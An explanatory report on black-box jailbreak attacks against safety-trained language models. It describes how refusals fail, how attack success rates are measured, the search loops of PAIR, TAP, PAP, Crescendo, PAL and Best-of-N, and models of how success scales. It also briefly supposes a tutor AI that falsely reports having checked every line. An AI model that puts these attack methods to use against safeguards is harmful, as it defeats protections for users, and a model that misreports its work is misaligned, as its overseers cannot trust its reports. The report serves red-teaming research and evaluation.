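# Query-only attacks on aligned language models and how their success varies with model size

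## What a query-only attack is, and how success and size are measured

A query-only attack, often called a black-box attack, is a search for prompts that make a safety-trained language model misbehave, by an attacker who sees only the model's replies. A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that build chatbots on such models train them further to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Anyone with an account can probe that training. The developers' own testers also do this, and their work is called red teaming.

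Bigger models are not obviously easier or harder to attack in this way. A more capable model follows instructions better, including malicious ones, and for that reason Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, repeat an older argument that safety has to scale with capability. But a more capable model may also be better at recognising the purpose of a disguised request. Published results seem to conflict, partly because researchers count success differently and partly because "bigger" can mean several things.

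### How refusals arise and why they fail

A model that has only been pretrained, on a very large body of text, does not reliably refuse any request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters. A second model rated 68.6% of the replies harmful, compared with 0% for the version that Meta had safety-trained.

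Developers usually align a language model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model prompts together with the replies they want, and adjust its weights so that each token of the wanted reply becomes more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. If some of the prompts are harmful and the wanted replies to those are refusals, the model learns to refuse. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. In the second stage, people compare replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce replies that score well. *RISA* (2026) traces this combination to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and also notes that heavy safety tuning makes models refuse safe prompts.

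Both stages change the odds of one reply over another, though neither is designed to erase what the model learned before. Qi and colleagues found that the change is mostly at the start of the reply. The safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions. When the researchers forced the raw model, which had no safety training, to begin with an apology and a refusal, its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also compared the raw and safety-trained versions token by token on harmful answers, and found the large differences in the first few tokens. As a result, when they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

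Qi and colleagues blame the training data and the reward. People do not naturally write examples in which a reply starts to help and then stops, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also blames the learning process, because the later words of a refusal follow so easily from the earlier ones that training on them teaches the model little. The evidence for this account comes largely from small open models, and the account may not fully apply to others. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three newer models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and found that the method changes how the model computes a refusal. None of the methods produced refusals that were at once spread widely through the network,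 harmless to capability and easy to correct with small edits.

The wording of a request also affects whether a model refuses it. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on harmful requests paired with refusals learn verbal cues, some of them harmless, and then refuse innocent requests that contain the same cues. Models also seem likely to answer some harmful requests that avoid the usual cues, although the paper is about refusals of innocent requests.

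When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it replaced the simple choice between complying and refusing with a method that judges the answer rather than the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call refusal training brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. According to OpenAI's article for a general audience, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the new method penalises unsafe content in the reply according to its severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness. An attacker can still look for a prompt that produces an unsafe answer, and OpenAI reports that the remaining mistakes are less severe.

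### What the attacker can see

Security researchers sort attacks by the attacker's access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as the ability to read the model's weights and internal activations, compute gradients (how a small change in one quantity would change another) and train the model further. Grey-box access exposes some of the model's inner workings. The most important of these for attacks on language models is usually the probability the model assigned to each token, because an attacker who sees the probability of refusal fall knows that a failed prompt was still an improvement. With black-box access, the attacker sends a prompt and reads the reply.

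Researchers use the term "black-box" loosely. *TASO* (2025) describes its access to commercial models as black-box but assumes that the interface returns log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. That is a grey-box attack under the stricter definition, which Luo and Han adopt and which the term "query-only" expresses. The distinction matters in practice because some commercial interfaces no longer return log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, the GPT-6 models do not return them while reasoning is on, and users cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. An outsider attacking either of those two models can therefore use only the text it returns.

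The best-known attack of 2023, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, needed far more than query access. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless tokens, that would make a model begin its reply by agreeing to the harmful request it was appended to. At each step, their algorithm used gradients to rank possible replacements for every token in the suffix, tested a random batch of the promising ones and kept the best. They ran 500 steps against 25 requests at once, on two to four open models whose weights they had.

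However, the finished suffix is just text, and it also worked on models that the researchers could only query. Across 388 harmful requests, the suffix built on all four open models succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 29.1% to GPT-4 and 1.8% to Claude 2. Without a suffix, the success rates were 1.8%, 8.0% and 0%, respectively. This is called a transfer attack because the attacker uses white-box access to one model to build a suffix that is then used against another through queries alone.

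Suffixes of this kind work much less well on newer models. With 15 attempts at each of 100 goals, Luo and Han measured success rates of 99% on GPT-3.5, 15% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4. The unaltered requests, also with 15 attempts, had success rates of 56%, 7% and 5%, so the suffixes did no better than the unaltered requests on Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the attacks that matter for current models use the target's replies to guide their search.

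### Jailbreaks and misalignment elicitation

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safety training teaches it to refuse. For example, if an AI homework tutor is trained never to give finished answers, a pupil who rewords a question until the tutor answers it has jailbroken the tutor. The pupil already knew what to ask for, and the attack was getting the tutor to provide it.

In misalignment elicitation, the attacker instead looks for prompts that lead the model to unwanted behavior, such as deception, that the prompt did not openly request. For example, a tester might ask the same tutor to check a long calculation, and the tutor might report that it checked every line when it skipped half of them. This deception would be very weak evidence of misalignment if the prompt had told the model to play a liar.

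*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "red teaming" for any such probing for undesirable behaviour, and researchers often report both kinds of search with the same statistic. For a jailbreak, the judge (the person, rule or model that decides what counts as a success) determines whether the reply gives the forbidden help, but for elicitation it has to determine whether the conduct was bad and whether the prompt had in effect ordered it.

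### Counting successes

That statistic is the attack success rate, or ASR. It comes in two main forms, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean. The per-attempt rate divides the number of successful replies by the number of replies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses this form, and reads it beside a baseline, the rate at which the same requests get violating replies with no attack at all. The per-goal rate counts goals, a goal being one forbidden request on the test list. With n goals and up to K attempts at each,

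ASR@K = (1/n) × (number of goals with at least one success in K attempts).

The per-attempt rate and ASR@10 can differ widely on the same data. If ten attempts at each of 100 goals produce 50 successes, the per-attempt rate is 5%, but ASR@10 can range from 5%, when all the successes fall on five easy goals, to 50%, when each falls on a different goal.

Even with a prompt that never changes, ASR@K tends to climb with K, because chatbots normally pick each token partly at random and a request that meets a refusal once may get an answer later. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and so the chance of at least one success is

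1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90, an example from Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. With 392 attempts, the chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 replies per goal and its rival scored 31% with one.

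Nguyen, Menon and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries at each unchanged request, one judge counted half of the requests as successes and a cruder judge counted all of them, though some of the replies were incoherent.

The formula is only a reference point. It assumes that attempts are independent, but an adaptive attack revises its prompt after each refusal, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. Goals also differ in difficulty, so using the average p in the formula overestimates the success rate. If p is 0.02 for half the goals and 0 for the other half, the average is still 0.01, but ASR@90 is about 42% instead of the 60% the formula gives.

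Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, on two Llama 2 models. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose because more goals went from practically no chance of success to a small chance. The notation can also mislead. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), a larger k means a stricter test of whether a prompt works consistently, so its ASR(k) can fall as k grows.

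### Size, capability, date and safety training

Model size is the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Capability is how well the model does on general tests, and researchers often use a single benchmark score to measure it. Release date and the amount of safety training are separate variables. All four tend to rise together because a developer's next flagship model has often been larger than its last and scores higher, and by the time it comes out, the developer has a longer record of known attacks to train against.

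This makes a drop like the one from 99% on GPT-3.5 to 15% on GPT-4o very hard to attribute to any one cause. The suffix method had been public since 2023, so developers of later models had time to prepare for it, whatever the size of their models. Another old family of prompts, which assign the model a fixed persona, did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han suggest this is probably because developers had trained against such prompts.

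Attack success can vary widely even when model size stays the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues attacked Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B, an open model that its makers trained on ChatGPT's outputs. An attack that rewrites requests persuasively succeeded on 22% of goals for Llama and on every goal for Vicuna, as scored by the same judge. Qi and colleagues found a larger change within a single model. Six steps of further training on harmful examples raised the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% without changing its parameter count. Capability can also change without a change in size. The GPT-6 models have a reasoning-effort setting that OpenAI advises developers to raise for difficult work, and raising it adds no parameters.

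Researchers can at least partly separate these factors when a developer publishes the weights of several model sizes from one generation. They can rarely do so with closed models, because developers seldom disclose those models' sizes. OpenAI, for example, introduces its GPT-6 models by intelligence, speed and cost. Price is a poor proxy for size because it also reflects hardware, demand and profit margin. Training compute would be a better one, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists it among the things companies disclose least. Companies' average transparency score in the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

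For closed models, an outsider can therefore measure how attack success varies with release date or a benchmark score, but any curve against parameter count relies on guesses. The success rate may also depend on more than the model. OpenAI runs classifiers on the output of its GPT-5.6 models as it is generated, and these can block an answer on cyber or biological misuse that the model would otherwise give. A test through the public interface measures that whole safeguard system, including the trained model.

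## How query-only attacks generate prompts

Almost every query-only attack runs the same loop. It proposes a prompt, sends it to the target, scores the reply and revises the prompt based on the score. The loop stops when a judge counts a reply as a success or the query budget runs out. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to describe very different attacks, including the gradient-based suffix search of Zou and colleagues.

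The hard part is scoring candidate prompts without token probabilities, because an attacker often gets two nearly identical refusals and needs some other reason to prefer one prompt. Some well-known jailbreaks avoid this problem because they require hardly any search. They use a fixed format that an attacker can apply to any request, such as a cipher or a many-shot prompt that fills the context with invented examples of compliance.

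Researchers published the four main search designs, PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, in 2023 and 2024. The original success rates are out of date because developers have since replaced nearly all the models involved, but later studies still use the procedures.

### PAIR: rewriting after each refusal

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which uses one language model to attack another. The attacker model starts with a goal, a description of its task and some examples of how it might revise a prompt. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. After a 0, the algorithm adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by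 a new prompt. The target receives none of this history because each prompt starts a new conversation.

Take the AI homework tutor again as the target, with the finished answer to one exercise as the goal. A run might go like this:

1. The attacker model has only the goal. It writes a first prompt, and the tutor declines and offers a hint. The judge returns 0.
2. The attacker model now has the first prompt, the refusal and the 0. Its assessment is that the prompt looked too much like a request for homework answers, and it rewrites the prompt accordingly. The tutor sets out the whole method but stops before the result. The judge returns 0.
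3. The attacker model has both attempts in front of it. Its assessment is that only the last step is missing, and it rewrites the prompt again. The tutor gives the answer, the judge returns 1, and the algorithm outputs the third prompt.

The run takes three queries, with scores of 0, 0 and 1. The progress between the first and second rounds appears only in the text of the replies, which PAIR can use because its attacker model reads them in full.

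In their main experiments, Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations in parallel for each goal, with at most three rounds in each, for a budget of 90 queries. They chose many short conversations after finding that most successes came on the first or second query of a conversation. Conversations of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker model kept repeating itself. The recommended form of PAIR therefore revises any one prompt at most twice, and much of its effectiveness probably comes from having 30 different starts.

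PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful goals against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It mostly failed against models with heavier safety training, succeeding on 4% of goals against Llama-2-7B, 3% against Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% against Claude 2.1. A successful search against Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents, whereas the suffix search of Zou and colleagues used about 256,000 queries per goal.

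The paper measures efficiency in queries per success, averaged only over the goals on which PAIR succeeded, so a low figure doesn't mean a model is easy to attack. The average was 13.7 queries for Claude Instant and 23.7 for GPT-4. But if every failed goal used its full 90 queries, PAIR made about 2,900 queries in total for each success on Claude Instant and about 120 on GPT-4.

Success also depended on the attacker model, but it did not rise consistently with the attacker's size. With Vicuna as the target, the open model Mixtral succeeded on 88% of goals as the attacker, the much smaller Vicuna on 78%, and GPT-3.5, which the paper lists as the largest of the three, on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its own safety training and because it had trouble keeping to the required output format.

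### TAP: a tree of candidates

Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, extends PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. As Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, describe it, each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes four revisions of every prompt still in play.
2. An evaluator model discards the revisions that have drifted away from the original goal. These never reach the target, so they cost no queries.
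3. The algorithm sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as a success, and the search stops there.
4. If there is no success, the algorithm keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts, each with its own history, and starts the next round from those.

The ten-point scale lets TAP rank prompts that fall short of full success, which PAIR's yes-or-no verdict does not allow. In the tutor example, the reply that set out the method but withheld the result might score 5, so TAP would keep that prompt and drop one that was flatly refused.

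With these settings and ten rounds, TAP can use up to about 340 queries per goal (4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight), but it usually stopped much sooner. On a list of 50 goals, TAP succeeded on 94% against GPT-4o with an average of 16.2 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 78% with an average of 40.3. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% and PAIR on 24%, but TAP used more queries on average (116.2 compared with 55). Against Llama-2-7B, TAP succeeded on two goals (4%) and PAIR on none.

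Mehrotra and colleagues also tested their method against GPT-4 Turbo with parts removed. The full version succeeded on 84% of goals with 22.5 queries. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search 40 times per goal to make up for the smaller number of prompts. This is some evidence that choosing between several revisions of a promising prompt helps in a way that restarting does not. Without the off-topic filter, success fell to 72% and the number of queries rose to 55.4. The search keeps only ten prompts per round, so off-topic prompts can push out all the useful ones.

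### PAP: persuasive rewording

Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) replace the conversation between attacker and target with a single message in ordinary language. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as logical appeal, expert endorsement and threats, and trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request using a named technique.

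In the first experiment, the researchers applied all 40 techniques to 42 harmful requests, with 20 variants of each combination, and sent the resulting 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5. No prompt depended on any earlier reply. GPT-3.5 refused all the unaltered requests, but some techniques, notably appeals to logic and to authority, succeeded more than 60% of the time in certain categories of harm, while threats did poorly.

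The paper's best-known result, a success rate of over 92%, comes from a second experiment that did use feedback. Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had worked in the first experiment. For each of 50 goals, they tried the 40 techniques one after another, each in a new session, until one succeeded according to the judge. They went through the list up to ten times, for a maximum of 400 prompts per goal. The method used the judge's verdicts to decide when to stop, but ignored the content of refusals.

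Under those conditions PAP succeeded on 92% of goals against Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 and 94% against GPT-3.5. After three passes through the list, it had succeeded on 68% of goals against Llama-2-7B, 88% against GPT-4 and 86% against GPT-3.5, and on none against Claude 1 or Claude 2. Zeng and colleagues point to GPT-4's higher rate in the early passes and suggest that a more capable model may respond better to persuasion, but after three passes the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was a single goal out of 50.

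Later studies use the name PAP for much smaller attacks. For example, *Jailbreak Distillation*, a 2025 benchmark paper, rewords each goal once with each of the five most effective techniques. That makes five prompts per goal, where Zeng and colleagues allowed 400, so success rates from the two papers are not comparable.

### Crescendo: a request spread over several turns

Crescendo spreads the request over a conversation. It begins with a harmless question on the general topic, then escalates in small steps, each referring to something the target has just written. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who has granted a small favour becomes more likely to grant a larger one.

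The automated version of the attack uses GPT-4 as the attacker model, which writes the questions. At each turn, the attacker model has the target's latest reply, a log of earlier questions with summaries of the answers, and a score for how far the target has moved towards the goal. If the target refuses, the algorithm deletes the question and the refusal from the target's conversation, but the attacker model keeps a record of both. It then tries a different question from the same point. This backtracking keeps refusals from building up in the target's context.

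Each Crescendo run allows ten turns and ten withdrawn questions, and Russinovich and colleagues made ten independent runs per goal. That comes to between 100 and 200 queries per goal, depending on whether a withdrawn question counts as a turn. Crescendo also needs a target that can access earlier turns of the conversation. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey of red teaming, notes that models with little or no memory of those turns resist it better.

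A small experiment on Llama-2-70B shows why the target's own words matter. The attack used three questions to try to get a paragraph containing a swear word. The researchers estimated success from the probability that the reply would open with "Sure" rather than "I", the usual first word of a refusal. The last question had a 99.9% probability of success when it followed the other two, but 17.3% when the first was left out. When the last question mentioned the forbidden word directly instead of referring to the model's own text, the probability fell below 1%. The experiment covers one mild goal on one model, and the first word of a reply is only a proxy for the rest, but the drop is very large for such a small change in wording.

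In ten runs on each of 50 goals, 56.2% of the runs against GPT-4 succeeded, and 98% of the goals had at least one successful run. Against Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%.

### One attack, four success rates

All four papers report results for PAIR on a model called GPT-4, the last three as a baseline for a newer method.

| Method | Most queries per goal | Success on GPT-4 | PAIR's success on GPT-4 in the same paper |
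|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 90 | 48% | 48% |
| TAP | about 340 | 90% | 60% |
| PAP, three passes | 120 | 88% | 54% |
| Crescendo, best of ten runs | 100 to 200 | 98% | 76% |

The figures in the last column range from 48% to 76% for nominally the same attack on the same target, but the conditions differed in almost every other way. Chao and colleagues used Mixtral as the attacker model, a conservative judge and 100 goals. Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as the attacker model, GPT-4 as the judge, 50 goals and an earlier release of GPT-4 as the target. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as the attacker model and gave PAIR ten tries.

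Readers can therefore compare the two figures within each row with some confidence, but the column of success rates is not a ranking. Even within a row, the new method's inventors chose the settings for both methods. Zeng and colleagues took the most care to equalise them, giving PAIR 40 parallel conversations of three rounds, or 120 queries, to match three passes through their own 40 techniques.

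### The judge inside the loop

Most tests use a judge to score finished outputs, but attacks also use one to decide what to do next. PAIR uses the judge's verdict to decide whether to continue. TAP does the same and also uses the judge's scores to choose which prompts to keep. Crescendo has three judges. One rates progress towards the goal, another checks the first one's reasoning, and the third detects refusals, which trigger backtracking.

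Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4, acting as judge, sometimes classified a reply as having done the task but still marked it a failure because the content broke the rules. They therefore added a second judge, which reads the first judge's explanation and can reverse the verdict.

A false positive from the judge ends the search early with a prompt that does not work, and if the researchers use the same judge for their final count, the error inflates the success rate. A false negative makes the attacker model discard a working prompt, so the search uses more queries, but it may well find another prompt that works.

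Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' most often, in 88% of cases, but it accepted 16% of the replies the experts had rejected. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, accepted only 7% of those but missed 47% of the real successes. The researchers chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount successes. That choice probably explains part of the low figure for PAIR in their own paper.

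Errors of this kind could in principle make the results of a long search unreliable. If a judge wrongly accepted each failed reply with a probability of 7%, independently of the others, then 90 failed replies would produce at least one false success 99.9% of the time. PAIR's score of 0% against Claude 2.1 shows that the errors do not accumulate so simply. A plain refusal is easy to classify, so most mistakes are likely to involve replies that partly comply. False successes would then be most likely for attacks that often produce such replies. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) repeated Crescendo on ten goals and found that the judge's verdicts did not always fit the paper's definition of success. The five attacks chosen for close study were carried out by hand.

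### Genetic and random search

An attacker can also search for prompts without a language model that reads the replies. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts. In each generation, it makes altered copies, often also combining parts of two prompts, then scores the results and keeps the best for the next generation. Random search changes a random piece of one prompt and keeps the change if the score improves.

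Neither method needs gradients, but both need a score that can distinguish slightly better prompts from slightly worse ones. A verdict on the response text is usually too coarse. If the model refuses all 100 altered prompts in a generation, the verdict provides no basis for choosing among them.

This is why the best-known genetic attack, AutoDAN, is not query-only. It starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote and favours changes that make a chosen reply more probable, and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) points out that an attacker cannot compute this probability for a black-box model. AutoDAN does take less GPU time than gradient search. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) ran it for up to 100 iterations, with five rounds of sentence-level changes for each round of paragraph-level changes. The attack took about 5 hours of GPU time on a standard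 list of goals, compared with around 24 hours for the gradient-based suffix search.

Some of that saving comes from the starting prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) observes that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that needs no computation, and that the computation counted for AutoDAN and one well-known random search likewise excludes the work of finding their starting prompts. It also argues that attacks built on such prompts are short-lived, because developers are likely to train later models against known templates.

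An attacker who sees only the model's text output can still run this kind of search by using a judge's graded score in place of the probability. Other methods don't select among prompts. Best-of-N sampling, for instance, sends many random variations of one request until one succeeds.

### What token probabilities add

*PAL* (Proxy-Guided Attack on LLMs) shows how much changes when an attacker can see token probabilities. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) wanted to run the suffix search of Zou and colleagues against commercial models, whose gradients they could not compute, so they used the gradients of an open model instead.

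At each step, PAL uses the stand-in's gradients to generate 128 candidate suffixes and keeps the 32 that score best on the stand-in. It then queries the target to measure how likely the reply is to start with the wanted opening after each of those 32. The most successful suffix becomes the starting point for the next step. PAL can also train the stand-in on the target's replies to make the two models more alike.

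The target's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and after a harmful request the wanted token was rarely among them. Sitawarin and colleagues recovered the missing values with a second query that used another option of the interface. A naive version of this method takes two queries for every token of the wanted opening. With an opening of 18 tokens and 32 candidates, one step would take 1,152 queries, and a budget of 25,000 would allow only 21 steps. PAL avoids most of these queries by dropping a candidate as soon as the target's reply differs from the wanted text.

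The attack succeeded on 48% of goals against Llama-2-7B, compared with 4% for the best earlier black-box attack. Against a version of GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 74%, compared with 58% for TAP. It cost about half as much as TAP, averaging $0.88 per success. A simpler version that replaces the stand-in with random search succeeded on 26% of goals against Llama-2-7B within 25,000 queries.

Sitawarin and colleagues describe PAL as working in a "black-box query-only setting", meaning that it needs neither the target's weights nor its gradients. It does need token probabilities, so this report does not count its results as query-only. The probabilities let PAL make progress through a long run of refusals that PAIR could not distinguish from one another. PAL as published cannot be used through an interface that returns no probabilities, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 models while they reason.

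PAL's results suggest that a model can resist some attacks without being robust. PAIR and TAP barely succeeded against Llama-2-7B in their inventors' own tests. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that attacks that use a language model to write prompts are limited to what that model would plausibly write, and that they may be weak tests of safety. But PAP's persuasive prompts are entirely readable, and they worked on most goals against the same Llama model without any access to probabilities. This suggests that the limit is not ordinary language as such.

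### How much computation an attack needs

Queries are a poor unit for comparing attacks of different kinds, since one step of a suffix search may involve more than a hundred passes through a model and one step of PAIR only a few. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead. One pass of a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about

2 × N × L

operations. A fixed template costs one pass through the target and one through the judge. PAIR adds a pass through the attacker model. Their version of the suffix search tests 128 candidates at each step and computes a gradient that they count as three more passes. Against Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the average computation at which the attack had succeeded on half the goals was 23 trillion operations for a collection of templates, 39 trillion for PAIR and 400 trillion for the suffix search.

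Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, use the same axis to compare four kinds of attack across several model families and sizes: optimisation-based search, self-refinement by a language model, selection among samples, and genetic algorithms. As computation rises, they find, the success score follows a saturating exponential, a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off. Such a curve generally has the form

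S(C) = S_max × (1 − e^(−C/C₀)),

where C is the computation spent, S_max is the ceiling and C₀ sets the pace. After C₀ operations the attack has reached 63% of its ceiling, and after three times as many, 95%. Repeated independent attempts at a single goal follow the same shape, with a ceiling of 100%. A lower ceiling means that more computation spent on the same method will not break the remaining cases.

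The prompt-based attacks tended to achieve more per operation than the optimisation-based ones. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared both kinds of update from the same starting state, and the prompt-based updates made more progress. Prompt-based attacks also often succeeded with prompts that were hard to detect. A plausible explanation is that a language model generates only sentences that make sense, whereas a token-by-token search mostly tries strings that do not.

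The advantage of rewriting the whole prompt may be greater against more capable targets. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) found that PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt, jailbroke GPT-4.1 in fewer iterations than an attack that changes only a suffix. The paper interprets this as a sign that stronger models resist random, incoherent text. The comparison is rough because each iteration of PAIR included many parallel attempts.

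Early successes are common in newer tests too. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Anthropic's Fable 5 came at the first step, and the gain from further steps had fallen sharply by the third. The paper concludes that deeper search brings diminishing returns. That is probably right about the return per query, but it does not show that feedback is useless. A search stops once it succeeds, so later steps are tried only on the goals that earlier steps failed on, and they would add fewer successes even if the prompts were improving.

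The ranking of two attacks can reverse depending on whether their effort is counted in steps or operations. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that discounts an attack's success by the number of steps it took. Under this score, the suffix search loses 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while PAP loses nothing because it takes a single step. PAIR loses more than the suffix search, which the paper attributes to PAIR using more resources per iteration. But Ehghaghi and colleagues count far fewer operations in a step of PAIR than in a step of the suffix search.

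Counting operations also makes large targets look harder to break than they are. By the formula, a query to a model with ten times the parameters takes ten times as many operations, even if the attack needs the same number of queries. The suffix search needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version, but the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters. Success rates after ten steps are better evidence of resistance. Between the smaller and larger models, they fell from 99% to 73% for the suffix search, from 99% to 94% for the templates and from 99% to 97% for PAIR. In this one family, size helped noticeably against the suffix search, which needs gradients, and hardly at all against PAIR.

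Success also depends on the type of harm the attacker wants to elicit. Wang and colleagues found misinformation generally easier to elicit than other harms, and Crescendo worked very well for political misinformation against every model Russinovich and colleagues tried. Against GPT-3.5, Zeng and colleagues found persuasion most effective for fraud and illegal activity, and less effective for hate and violence. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that harassment took roughly five times as much effort to elicit as cybercrime from a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. They suspect that safety training data covers some harms much more thoroughly than others. Two test lists with different mixes of harms can therefore give different success rates for the same attack on the same model.

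## Mathematical models of attack success

Best-of-N jailbreaking is the easiest attack to model mathematically, because no attempt depends on the result of an earlier one. The attacker makes small random changes to the text of a request, such as capitalizing some letters, and sends each altered copy to the target until a judge flags a reply as harmful or N attempts have failed. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried this attack on 159 harmful requests, up to 10,000 times each, and checked the flagged replies by hand. It succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models, so the results are now mainly useful for showing how the success rate grew with N.

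Hughes and colleagues found that the growth roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR@N) ≈ c × N^(−d),

where c and d are constants that they fitted separately for each target (log is the natural logarithm here and below). When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR@N, which is the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts. A power law therefore means that each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share by the same factor. For text prompts, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although the predictions were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break. The exponent d was similar for many of the targets, which differed mainly in c.

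The attack seems to work by exploiting randomness, and it rarely finds a prompt that works reliably. Text prompts that had succeeded once produced harmful replies only about 30% of the time when they were sent again. It therefore makes sense to describe each goal by a probability p of success per attempt.

### Why success grows slowly

If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. This falls exponentially with N, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the Best-of-N data and found that each goal follows the exponential curve, but the average over goals does not, because p varies so much between goals.

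The simplest way to derive the slower curve is to assume that p varies across goals according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

To find the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts, we average (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes the second exponent, from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the integral has a known form:

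unbroken share = [Γ(a+b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b+N) / Γ(a+b+N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N the second bracket approaches N^(−a), and so

unbroken share ≈ [Γ(a+b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a).

After N attempts, most goals whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/N have been broken, and most with p well below 1/N have not. If p follows a Beta distribution with first shape parameter a, the share of goals with p below 1/N is roughly proportional to N^(−a), so the share still unbroken after N attempts shrinks at about the same rate.

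With a = 0.4 and b = 4, the average p is about 9%. If every goal had this p, about 7 goals in 100,000 would remain unbroken after 100 attempts. With the Beta mixture, 26% of goals remain unbroken after 100 attempts, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. Attacks break the easy goals almost immediately, so nearly all the later attempts go to goals on which attempts rarely succeed.

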